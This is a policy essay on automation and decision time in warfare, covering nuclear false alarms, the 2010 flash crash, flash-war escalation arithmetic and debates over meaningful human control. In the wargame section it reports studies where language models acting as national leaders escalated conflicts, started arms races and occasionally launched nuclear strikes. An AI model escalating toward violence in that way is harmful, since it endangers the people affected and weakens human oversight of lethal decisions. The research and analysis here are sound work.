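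In one of these alarms, Brzezinski nearly woke President Carter. According to Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, Odom called at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), in Arms Control Today, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and its false missile count jumped similarly.

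### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that a siren sounded, a red screen flashed, and the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches either. He recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

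Russia's best-known false alarm began on 25 January 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the operators. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, officers could see that it was not heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to a decision, and Russia has not published a detailed timeline.

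| Alarm | What corrected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | No second radar saw the missile, and the time of impact passed | Minutes |
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Doubts within 1 minute, ruled false in under 6 |
| 3 June 1980 | Sensors showed nothing, and displays disagreed | Recognised within minutes, alert over after 33 |
| September 1983 | Petrov's knowledge of what an attack should look like, then waiting | Certainty after 23 minutes |
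| January 1995 | Further tracking of the rocket | Several minutes |

People corrected false alarms fastest by checking them against other sensors. This worked best when a computer was at fault, because the sensors were working properly. When a sensor was wrong, as in October 1979 and 1983, people had to wait for a different sensor or rely on background knowledge. Waiting until the predicted time of impact gives the clearest answer, but by then it is too late to launch the ICBMs before they are hit.

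Chambers and colleagues point out that American officers identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons, and they consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely. The record is reassuring about routine errors, but it contains few serious cases. If each of the four alarms that reached the second-level conference had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all four would still have ended well about two times in three. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Petrov's belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles would have been less convincing if a war had already begun. Chambers and colleagues see more danger in leaders misjudging a situation during a conflict than in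 a false alarm in peacetime.

### Would AI detection give leaders more time?

Some proponents of AI in early warning argue that it would recognise an attack faster and make fewer mistakes, leaving leaders more of the half-hour. For this to work, three things have to be true:

1. Software can assess a warning sooner than officers do now.
2. Officers do not use up the saved time checking the software.
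3. The president can use the extra minutes to make a better decision.

Blair's schedule suggests a limit to how much time software could save. The satellites already detect a launch within a minute and send the data at once. The warning teams then take about three minutes to report their confidence, and this is the step AI could shorten. It could not make the missiles appear on radar any sooner, and getting the president and advisers on the phone takes up to five minutes however good the detection is. If the assessment became instantaneous and everything else stayed the same, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

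Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking the software could use up this gain. A system's high average accuracy in tests doesn't show whether it is right about the warning on the screen. Researchers have found that AI can make errors that a person looking at the same data would easily avoid. Finding out why the software reached its answer is often hard, and trying takes time. Since a single false detection could start a nuclear war, Amoroso and colleagues think officers would have to investigate every detection. In the example, two minutes of extra checking would reduce the president's gain to one minute, and four minutes would leave the president with less time than today.

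Their argument shows that the gain could disappear, but not that it would, because they give no durations. Officers can also sometimes check an answer without understanding how the machine produced it. In November 1979 officers noticed within a minute that the sensors contradicted the display, long before anyone knew what had gone wrong. An AI system might need no more checking than today's computers if officers can still see the raw satellite and radar data separately. The objection is much stronger if the software merges all the sensors into one assessment, because officers then have nothing independent to compare it with. Officers might also not check at all, because of the automation bias that Horowitz and colleagues worry about here.

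More minutes would not necessarily improve the decision either. If the assessment came three minutes sooner, the briefing could end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, but the radars would still confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. The extra time would be useful for reaching an adviser or explaining the options, which the president may never have discussed in detail. But it would not help much in deciding whether the attack is real, because it comes before the most important new evidence.

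Software that makes fewer mistakes might be more valuable than software that is faster. Satellites compare the heat they detect with the known heat signatures of missiles, and AI might be better at telling missiles from fires or reflected sunlight. It could learn from many test launches. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so its performance in the case that matters most would depend on simulations. And because real attacks are so rare, most of the software's alarms would still be false.

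AI could in principle give hours of warning instead of minutes by detecting preparations for a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of this kind, though not specifically through AI. Horowitz and colleagues agree that software could search large amounts of intelligence for unusual activity, but doubt that it could estimate how likely an attack is. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears. The Soviet Union tried something similar with a computer program called VRYAN, which was meant to show its leaders when American superiority made a pre-emptive strike necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the leaders' fear of the United States.

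### Longer or shorter crises

Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation could lengthen or shorten a crisis, depending on which step a country automates and how secure it feels. Faster transmission of orders can give leaders more time, because they can decide later and still launch before impact. Saving two minutes after the president's decision helps more than saving two minutes before the briefing, because the president could use the extra time to wait for radar data. But faster transmission also removes steps at which somebody might notice a mistake. Russian and American missiles that normally have no wartime target can reportedly receive one within about ten seconds, which helps a leader who has good reason to launch but also makes an accidental launch more dangerous.

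The Soviet Perimeter system shows how automation could reduce the pressure on leaders to decide. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the military leadership did not order it to halt, it waited about 15 minutes to an hour, then passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was and whether the military ever put it into service. The safety of such a system depends on its sensors and on the few people in the bunker, who would have little outside information.

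A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to accept these risks and to set its warning systems to avoid missing an attack, even if that causes more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about a missed attack, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. The same detection software could therefore give one government time to wait for confirmation and prompt another to act sooner.

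Petrov's screen showed the words for "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system that reports what it measured would be less likely to mislead its operator. The operator would then have the extra step of working out what the flash was, but Petrov caught the error at that step.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that an American representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, repeated a broader US commitment in October 2025. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of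 nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment with Britain and France, and Congress has since put the same language into law.

The US-Chinese statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning that leads to it. The American wording could cover the warning too, since it informs the president's decision. But that wording only requires a person to take part. It does not prohibit AI from analysing the sensor data, or specify how much time the person must have or what they must be able to check. An officer who approves an AI system's assessment after a few seconds would arguably satisfy it. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the nuclear powers seem to agree on leaving the decision to people, but have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations for them or help select a response. A president could therefore make the final decision personally, as all these commitments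 require, but base it on a warning that nobody had time to verify.

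## Automated forces that react to each other, and estimates of the total delay

In the accidents described so far, the aircraft under fire had no weapons that returned fire automatically. If an enemy's weapons do, one mistaken shot can start an exchange that continues until someone understands and stops it. The feared result is a "flash war", named after the "flash crashes" of automated stock markets.

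### The flash-war argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Two hostile forces keep automated weapons so close together that either could destroy much of the other within seconds.
2. Neither side can afford to wait for a person, so both let their weapons reply by themselves.
3. One weapon fires by mistake, or makes a move that the other side's software wrongly treats as an attack.
4. The other side's software replies, the first side's software replies to that, and the replies get stronger.
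5. By the time people understand what is happening, the losses are so great that leaders continue the war deliberately.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) illustrates the first two steps with swarms of drones facing each other in a crisis. A coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other in the seconds its missiles take to arrive, so the software has to react fast. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) adds that a weapon without a radio link to an operator avoids the delay between command and response, which gives it an advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. The paper quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that the United States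 might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more.

Altmann and Sauer, both members of ICRAC, also acknowledge that militaries have a motive to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways the third step can happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for example because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not realise that its opponent will see the act as an escalation. Supervision probably helps more against accidental escalation, because an operator may recognise a malfunction but has no obvious reason to stop a weapon that is following its instructions.

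The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* supports the fourth step by arguing that nobody can test or foresee how two adversaries' autonomous systems will interact. This seems right, since neither side can run the other's software in advance. But an unpredictable exchange might also die out, so unpredictability alone does not explain why the replies would get stronger.

A flash war might not require autonomous weapons. In a fictional one described by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and American and Chinese leaders authorised a limited nuclear exchange themselves.

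### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual model for a flash war is the "flash crash" of the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which reports an investigation by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

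Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. A mutual-fund company then began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The mutual-fund company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to each other. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared.

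| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The automated sale begins |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-Mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
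| about 2:51 | The automated sale ends |
| about 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

No person ordered the pause. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the exchange's software pauses trading when the latest price would trigger a series of waiting orders that would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-Mini was six points in either direction. The software had paused the same contract several times during the financial crisis of 2008.

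CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause. The driving experiments suggest that this is hardly enough time for a person to understand an unfamiliar situation, so the new buy orders probably came from software, or from people who had been watching the fall for several minutes. The pause therefore seems to have helped mainly by interrupting the chain of automatic sales. The program that had added to the fall kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, while prices rose.

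In testimony that May, CME Group pointed out that the E-Mini and the equivalent shares fell almost in step until the pause, after which the E-Mini stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the pause helped, although CME has an interest in praising its own software and the market might have turned without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also concluded that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

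People needed much longer than five seconds in the second part of the crash, which affected individual shares. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could assess whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand but could keep up with only some of the shares. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices took about 15 minutes to return to normal, although the people involved were professionals at their desks.

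The instructions given to the program also mattered. Within the previous year, the same company had made another sale of at least this size, using manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. A calmer market may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably came from the instructions, since the computers were presumably about as fast on both occasions.

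### Where the comparison with markets fails

In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and that battlefields have no equivalent. An exchange can impose a pause because every order passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. No shared authority can impose one on two enemies. One side could build a pause into its own weapons, but the other could attack during it.

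Markets can also undo some of the damage. SEC testimony describes how officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard after trading closed on 6 May. They cancelled all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the fall, which reversed more than 20,000 trades. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed, and the deaths may become a reason to keep fighting. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asks how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speed, and suspects that leaders may not be able to end one politically until people have suffered.

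In other ways, a war may be easier to stop than a market crash. A market needs buyers, so when many firms stopped trading at once, some prices fell even further. A weapon that stops firing gives the enemy one fewer attack to answer. Weapons also run out, whereas a trading computer can send thousands of buy or sell orders at almost no cost.

A pause also has to cover enough of the system. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges traded normally. The CFTC and SEC staff reported that some suspected orders had moved to exchanges with fewer buyers and made the fall worse, while others thought the slowdown had helped. A military pause could fail similarly if one battery stops firing and the software passes its targets to another. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless sees automatic pauses as a promising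 model for military AI.

### How many replies before a person steps in

Simple arithmetic shows when an exchange between machines would get out of hand. Let one cycle be the time from one side's attack to the other side's reply. Then

number of replies = time to intervention / length of one cycle

strength of the last reply = strength of the first attack × rⁿ

where n is the number of replies and r is the strength of each reply relative to the attack before it.

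Suppose that people need 300 seconds to intervene, about as long as the Gettysburg's strike group went without a stop order, and that a cycle takes 2 seconds. There are then 150 replies:

| Each reply, compared with the attack before it | Strength of the 150th reply (first attack = 1) | All attacks added together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% weaker | less than 0.0005 | 20 |
| Equally strong | 1 | 151 |
| 5% stronger | about 1,500 | about 32,000 |

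A small difference in the response rule therefore determines whether the exchange dies out or grows enormously. Even the exchange that dies out does 20 times as much damage as the first attack alone, if damage is proportional to the strength of each attack.

The two sides may not know which kind of exchange they are in. Suppose both program their weapons to reply 5% more weakly than each attack they suffer, but their sensors overestimate each attack by 10%. Each reply is then 4.5% stronger than the attack before it (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045), and the 150th reply is about 740 times as strong as the first attack. Each side would see the other escalating, even though both were trying to calm the situation.

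Ammunition limits this growth. If the first attack is a single drone, an exchange that grows by 5% per reply would require about 32,000 drones in five minutes. If the two sides have only 200 between them, they run out after about 48 replies, or 96 seconds, and the fighting ends more than three minutes before anybody could have stopped it. A commander who worries about a flash war could therefore limit the damage by keeping fewer armed drones within range.

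Flight time can matter more than computing speed. If each side waits for a missile to land before replying, and the missile flies for 120 seconds, only two or three replies fit into 300 seconds. At 5% growth, the third is 16% stronger than the first attack. To reach the 1,500-fold increase in three replies, each would have to be more than 11 times as strong as the one before. If the software takes 2 seconds to decide and the missile 120 seconds to arrive, halving the computing time shortens the cycle by less than 1%. For drones that are one second's flight apart and need one second to decide, the same change shortens the cycle by a quarter.

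This protection disappears if the software replies as soon as it detects a launch. The cycle could then return to 2 seconds, and about 60 replies could be on their way before the first missile lands. A force that waits for the impact may lose some of its weapons, but it gives people two minutes to find out whether the launch was a mistake. People can also use that time to destroy the missiles in flight if they have an abort command.

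The delay also depends on whether the weapons fire only in reply to an attack or keep attacking until no targets are left. If both sides' weapons only reply, one side can end the exchange by holding fire after the next attack, because the other side's weapons then have nothing to reply to. The relevant delay is therefore that of the side that intervenes sooner. If the weapons keep attacking, people on both sides have to stop them.

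The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. This suggests that exchanges between unmanned forces may tend to die out, as long as people decide when and how to respond and nobody is killed.

The same article argues that drones make escalation more likely, because leaders take greater risks when no crew is in danger. It cites an exchange in February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had come from Syria and then struck the airbase it was launched from. Syrian missiles shot down an Israeli F-16 during the strike, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia eventually intervened to calm the situation. The replies became much stronger after a crewed aircraft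 was lost, so a constant value of r is a simplification. People made these decisions, so an exchange can grow without machine speed.

Slower exchanges leave people time to reconsider. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. He would have had no time to cancel it if software with a two-second cycle had been carrying out the order. The United States used cyber attacks against Iranian radar and missile batteries instead.

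### Wargames and simulations

For its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the American research institute RAND ran a wargame involving forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, which is dangerous because the setting that shows the most resolve may also leave people least able to stop the weapon.

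The report suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If so, when one force holds back, the other may not respond any less strongly. But RAND's summary of the game gives no reaction times, so the game is better evidence of how commanders might use autonomous weapons than of how fast fighting would escalate.

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which the same model controlled all eight fictional nations. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no conflict. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 types of action, ranging from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the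 consequences before the next day began.

All five models tested showed some escalation, often suddenly, and most escalated even without an initial conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models, from 2023, are long out of date, and one of them, GPT-4-Base, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

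In a later experiment, *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) isolated the factors behind such choices by asking a model to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. The experiment used 640 versions of the question, each asked 100 times. The main model, GPT-4o mini, averaged 35. High domestic support for war raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by much less.

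Chupilkin also varied whether the opportunity to invade was closing soon or would last for a year. In most scenarios this did not significantly change GPT-4o mini's scores, though it had more effect on those of more sophisticated models. Average scores on the same questions ranged from about 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If armies used models to recommend responses, the strength of those responses might therefore depend heavily on which model each army chose.

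Both studies measured choices but not time. In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, each turn represents one day however quickly the model answers, and Chupilkin's questions involve no sequence of replies. The studies are relevant to r, the strength of each reply, but don't show how many replies would occur before a person stepped in.

Wargames and simulations also make it easy to blame technology too much. Another RAND report, written for the US Air Force, found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence but is not the main cause. The risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict. Two governments that expect war may be more likely to choose rules that make an exchange escalate.

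### Published estimates of the total delay

The number of replies depends directly on the time to intervention, but published figures measure that time between different start and end points. The table includes cases without weapons because few cases with weapons have usable times.

| Case and source | Start | End | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii alert, Federal Communications Commission | False alert goes out | Agency's director tells the governor it is false | 2 minutes | Official chronology |
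| Hawaii alert, same source | False alert goes out | Correction goes out | 38 minutes | Official chronology |
| November 1979 alarm, US defense secretary | False data appears | Officers rule it false | under 6 minutes | Official report |
| June 1980 alarm, US defense secretary | False data appears | Bomber alert ends | 33 minutes | Official report |
| Soviet alarm of 1983, Petrov | Warning appears | Petrov is certain it is false | 23 minutes | Memory |
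| USS Gettysburg, Navy investigators | First report of the engagement | Still no order to stop | almost 5 minutes | Investigation |
| 2010 crash, MarketWatch | Firms' systems pause | Most share prices are normal | about 15 minutes | Market data |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, Blair | Missiles launch | President gives the order | 17 to 17.5 minutes | Expert estimate |
| Urgent US military report, Marine Corps | Unit becomes aware | National command centre hears | up to 15 minutes | Rule |
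| Cyber intrusions, Mandiant | Attacker gets in | Somebody detects it | 14 days (median) | Investigated cases |

None of these times runs from an automatic weapon's mistaken shot to a person stopping the weapon. The Gettysburg case comes closest, but the ship's captain ordered the shots, and the investigators' figure is only a minimum time for the missing stop order. The 15 minutes in the stock market include the time prices took to recover after people understood what had happened, so they are an upper limit on the time to awareness.

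Several familiar figures are not estimates of the total delay. Vice Admiral Cooper's 9 to 15 seconds is the time available to a destroyer captain, the 2.72-second average for drivers covers only taking the controls, and the five-second minimum from Americans for Responsible Innovation is a proposed rule.

Most of the observed times are in minutes, but they may overstate how long people usually need, because quick corrections are less likely to become public, as with the shootdowns. The people in the table also had very different tasks. Petrov had to judge whether a war had begun, while the Hawaiian staff mainly had to correct an alert they knew was false.

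### Adding up the stages

No complete measurement of the total delay exists, so any estimate has to add up its separate stages. The table does this for three imagined cases. In the first, a ship's defence system launches an interceptor at a friendly aircraft, and an operator at a console can abort it without asking anyone. In the second, one operator supervises a drone swarm that starts attacking the wrong vehicles. In the third, unmanned forces exchange fire across a border, and only a regional commander far from the border can order them to stop.

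| Stage | Ship defence (seconds) | Drone swarm (seconds) | Border clash (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0–1 | 1–10 | 0–1 |
| Alert | 1–2 | 1–5 | 2–15 |
| Noticing | 1–5 | 2–120 | 0–1 |
| Understanding | 5–30 | 10–60 | 2–15 |
| **Time to awareness** | **7–38** | **14–195** | **4–32** |
| Decision | 2–10 | 2–15 | 1–10 |
| Transmission | 1–5 | 1–30 | 1–6 |
| Effect | 1–2 | 1–10 | 0–1 |
| **Time to intervention** | **11–55** | **18–250** | **6–49** |

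The ranges are illustrative assumptions, chosen to be broadly consistent with the evidence. The lower figures for understanding are for a simple situation, since people in the driving experiments needed several seconds just to count the cars around them. The noticing time for the swarm is long because other drones may already be waiting for attention. The alert stage for the border clash includes reports up the chain of command, and its upper end is the American 15-minute limit. The 15 minutes for understanding match the time share prices took to return to normal in 2010.

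On the ship, understanding takes about half of the total delay at both ends of the range. If the interceptor reaches the friendly aircraft after 20 seconds, as in the example at the start, only a quick operator can save the aircraft. Faster transmission would shorten the delay by at most four seconds, while already knowing which friendly aircraft were nearby might shorten it by 20.

For the swarm, the longest stage depends on how busy the operator is. An operator with nothing else to do spends 10 of the 18 seconds understanding the problem, but a busy one may take two minutes to notice it. Giving a busy operator fewer drones would help more than improving the explanation on the screen. In the border clash, the alert and understanding stages together take about two thirds of the total delay, mostly because the person who can stop the fighting is not the person who sees it first.

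The upper totals assume that every stage is slow. That would be unlikely if the delays were independent, but one cause can lengthen several stages. Jamming can delay both the report and the stop order, and a large attack can leave everybody busy. The delay can also exceed the upper totals. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had about seven minutes and never understood what they were shooting at.

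A shorter delay can still allow more escalation if the forces react to each other faster. The swarm's operator intervenes more than ten times as fast as the border commander at both ends of the range. If an enemy swarm replies in 2-second cycles, there is time for 9 to 125 replies before the operator intervenes. At 5% growth per reply, the last is between 1.6 and 445 times as strong as the first attack. If the border forces use missiles that fly for two minutes, and each side waits for the impact before replying, there is time for only 3 to 24 replies, and the last is between 1.2 and 3.2 times as strong as the first attack.

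The border clash would be easier still to contain if an operator on the spot could order a halt without permission. If that operator took no longer than the swarm's operator, there would be time for at most two replies. But the operator might not know whether the fire from across the border was a malfunction or the start of an invasion, and if it was an invasion, halting could mean losing the position.

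## What meaningful human control requires when time is short

The swarm operator in the last example may need four minutes to stop an attack on the wrong vehicles, but is officially in charge throughout. Since 2013, governments, campaigners and philosophers have argued about whether such a person is really in control. Most use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires and how much time it takes.

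### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to British ministers' promise that weapons would always be "under human control". Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) cited a 2011 Ministry of Defence document about unmanned aircraft that report possible targets to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire without the supervisor's approval, and considered this legal if the software could apply the laws of war. Somebody would still have programmed the aircraft and sent it out, so a government could call even this human control.

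Article 36 demanded meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Under this standard, people need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) adds that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is not in control. It also describes a sensor-fused shell, which leaves the final choice of target to its sensors. A commander fires the shell at a chosen area, where it searches for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and attacks the first match, which could be a school bus. The commander's control depends on keeping the area small and the search short enough to know what else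 is there.

Article 36 (2016) made time an explicit part of the definition of meaningful human control, asking for "timely" human judgment and the potential for "timely" intervention. A judgment can be untimely because it comes too late to stop the weapon, or because it comes so early that the information behind it is out of date when the weapon fires. None of these papers gives a limit in seconds or hours.

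### Three other accounts

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set a lower standard. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and to know enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully. The weapon must also be well designed and tested, and its operators trained. They set no minimum time for the decision. They note that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy known only from sensors, and they count this as meaningful control.

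They test any definition against weapons that militaries already use. An article on Just Security that lists the same three components argues that a definition misses the point if it rules out many weapons that have caused no controversy for decades.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey asks for much more. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five arrangements:

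| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software provides | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves a target that software selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing | Unacceptable |

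Sharkey bases these verdicts on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, tend to believe what they are told and ignore missing evidence. For instance, they may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy because they haven't noticed the wolf attacking his goats. One of Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control is therefore "sufficient time for deliberation" on the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may cause.

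He cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as errors caused by demands for a fast veto. The shootdowns support his argument less than he suggests, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and no public account gives times for the other shootdown. His legal objection to a veto is stronger. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, whereas a veto lets the attack go ahead unless somebody objects. But this objection concerns attacks on people, so it hardly applies to a gun that fires at missiles.

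Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted Sharkey's levels so that the control required varies with the weapon and the situation. In their view, a human must act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which mentions time. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. A ship's gun fails this condition if it fires at a damaged friendly jet flying straight towards the ship, because the crew has good reason not to shoot. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them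 responsible for its effects. In principle, a system could meet both conditions while working too fast for anyone to follow, and a slow system would not automatically meet either.

The table applies the four accounts to a ship's gun in automatic mode, a munition like the Harpy that searches for enemy radars, and a strike on a person, which an operator has two seconds to approve.

| | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Two-second approval |
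|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Possibly controlled, if the area, duration and types of target are narrow | Doubtful, because it searches a wide area | Not controlled |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled, if the crew is informed and trained | Depends on what the crew knows about the area | Not controlled, unless the operator already knows the target |
| Sharkey | Not controlled (level 4) | Not controlled (level 5) | Not controlled (level 3) |
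| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether the gun responds to the crew's reasons | Depends on whether it can respond to a reason to spare a radar | The approval adds little |

The two-second approval does worst, although it is the only case with a human in the loop. The United States prefers the term "judgment" because "control" might imply constant manual input, but it takes a similar view. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

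### The argument from time

The case that very fast weapons escape human control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A use of force is under meaningful control only if somebody can judge that particular use.
2. Judging it takes a minimum time.
3. Some engagements leave less time than that.
4. Those engagements are therefore not under meaningful human control.

The ship's gun clearly leaves too little time, since several close-in systems fire about six seconds after detecting a target, and people in the driving experiments needed about that long for even a simple choice. The dispute is about what counts as "that particular use" of force. According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), people who speak of meaningful human control may mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions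 or over individual attacks. Nobody judges the use of force if it is a single burst of fire, but if it is the defence of the ship during a raid, the captain judged it when switching the gun on.

Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several shots at several objects, if the attack is limited in space and time. This broader reading of "attack" seems reasonable for a ship's gun that reaches only a few kilometres, fires only at fast objects approaching the ship and stays on only during a raid. It becomes less reasonable if the crew leaves the gun on for weeks near a busy airport.

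The crew of a radar-hunting munition may have hours to deliberate before launch, and the munition may then search for hours more. Nobody judges the strike on a particular radar, because the designers did not build in a request for approval. The argument from time therefore does not apply, but the conclusion may still be right for the other reason, that the judgment comes too early.

A simple model shows how quickly an early judgment can go out of date. If unexpected objects arrive at random, then

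chance that at least one arrives = 1 − e^(−a × A × t)

where a is the number of arrivals per square kilometre per hour, A the area and t the time in hours. Suppose that one unexpected object arrives per 100 square kilometres per hour. A gun that covers a radius of 2 km for 15 minutes has a 3% chance of encountering one. A munition that searches 400 square kilometres for two hours can expect eight, and is almost certain to encounter at least one. (All these figures are invented.) A radar-hunter would ignore most such objects, but its warhead could still kill people who had stopped beside the radar. As Article 36 notes, the environment matters too, because a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

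Almost everyone agrees that somebody should judge each individual strike on a person. An operator who approves a strike in two seconds does not have time to understand an unfamiliar scene, so the approval is not meaningful control. The military usually has more time than that to strike the target but has chosen to use only two seconds, and the obvious remedy is to wait.

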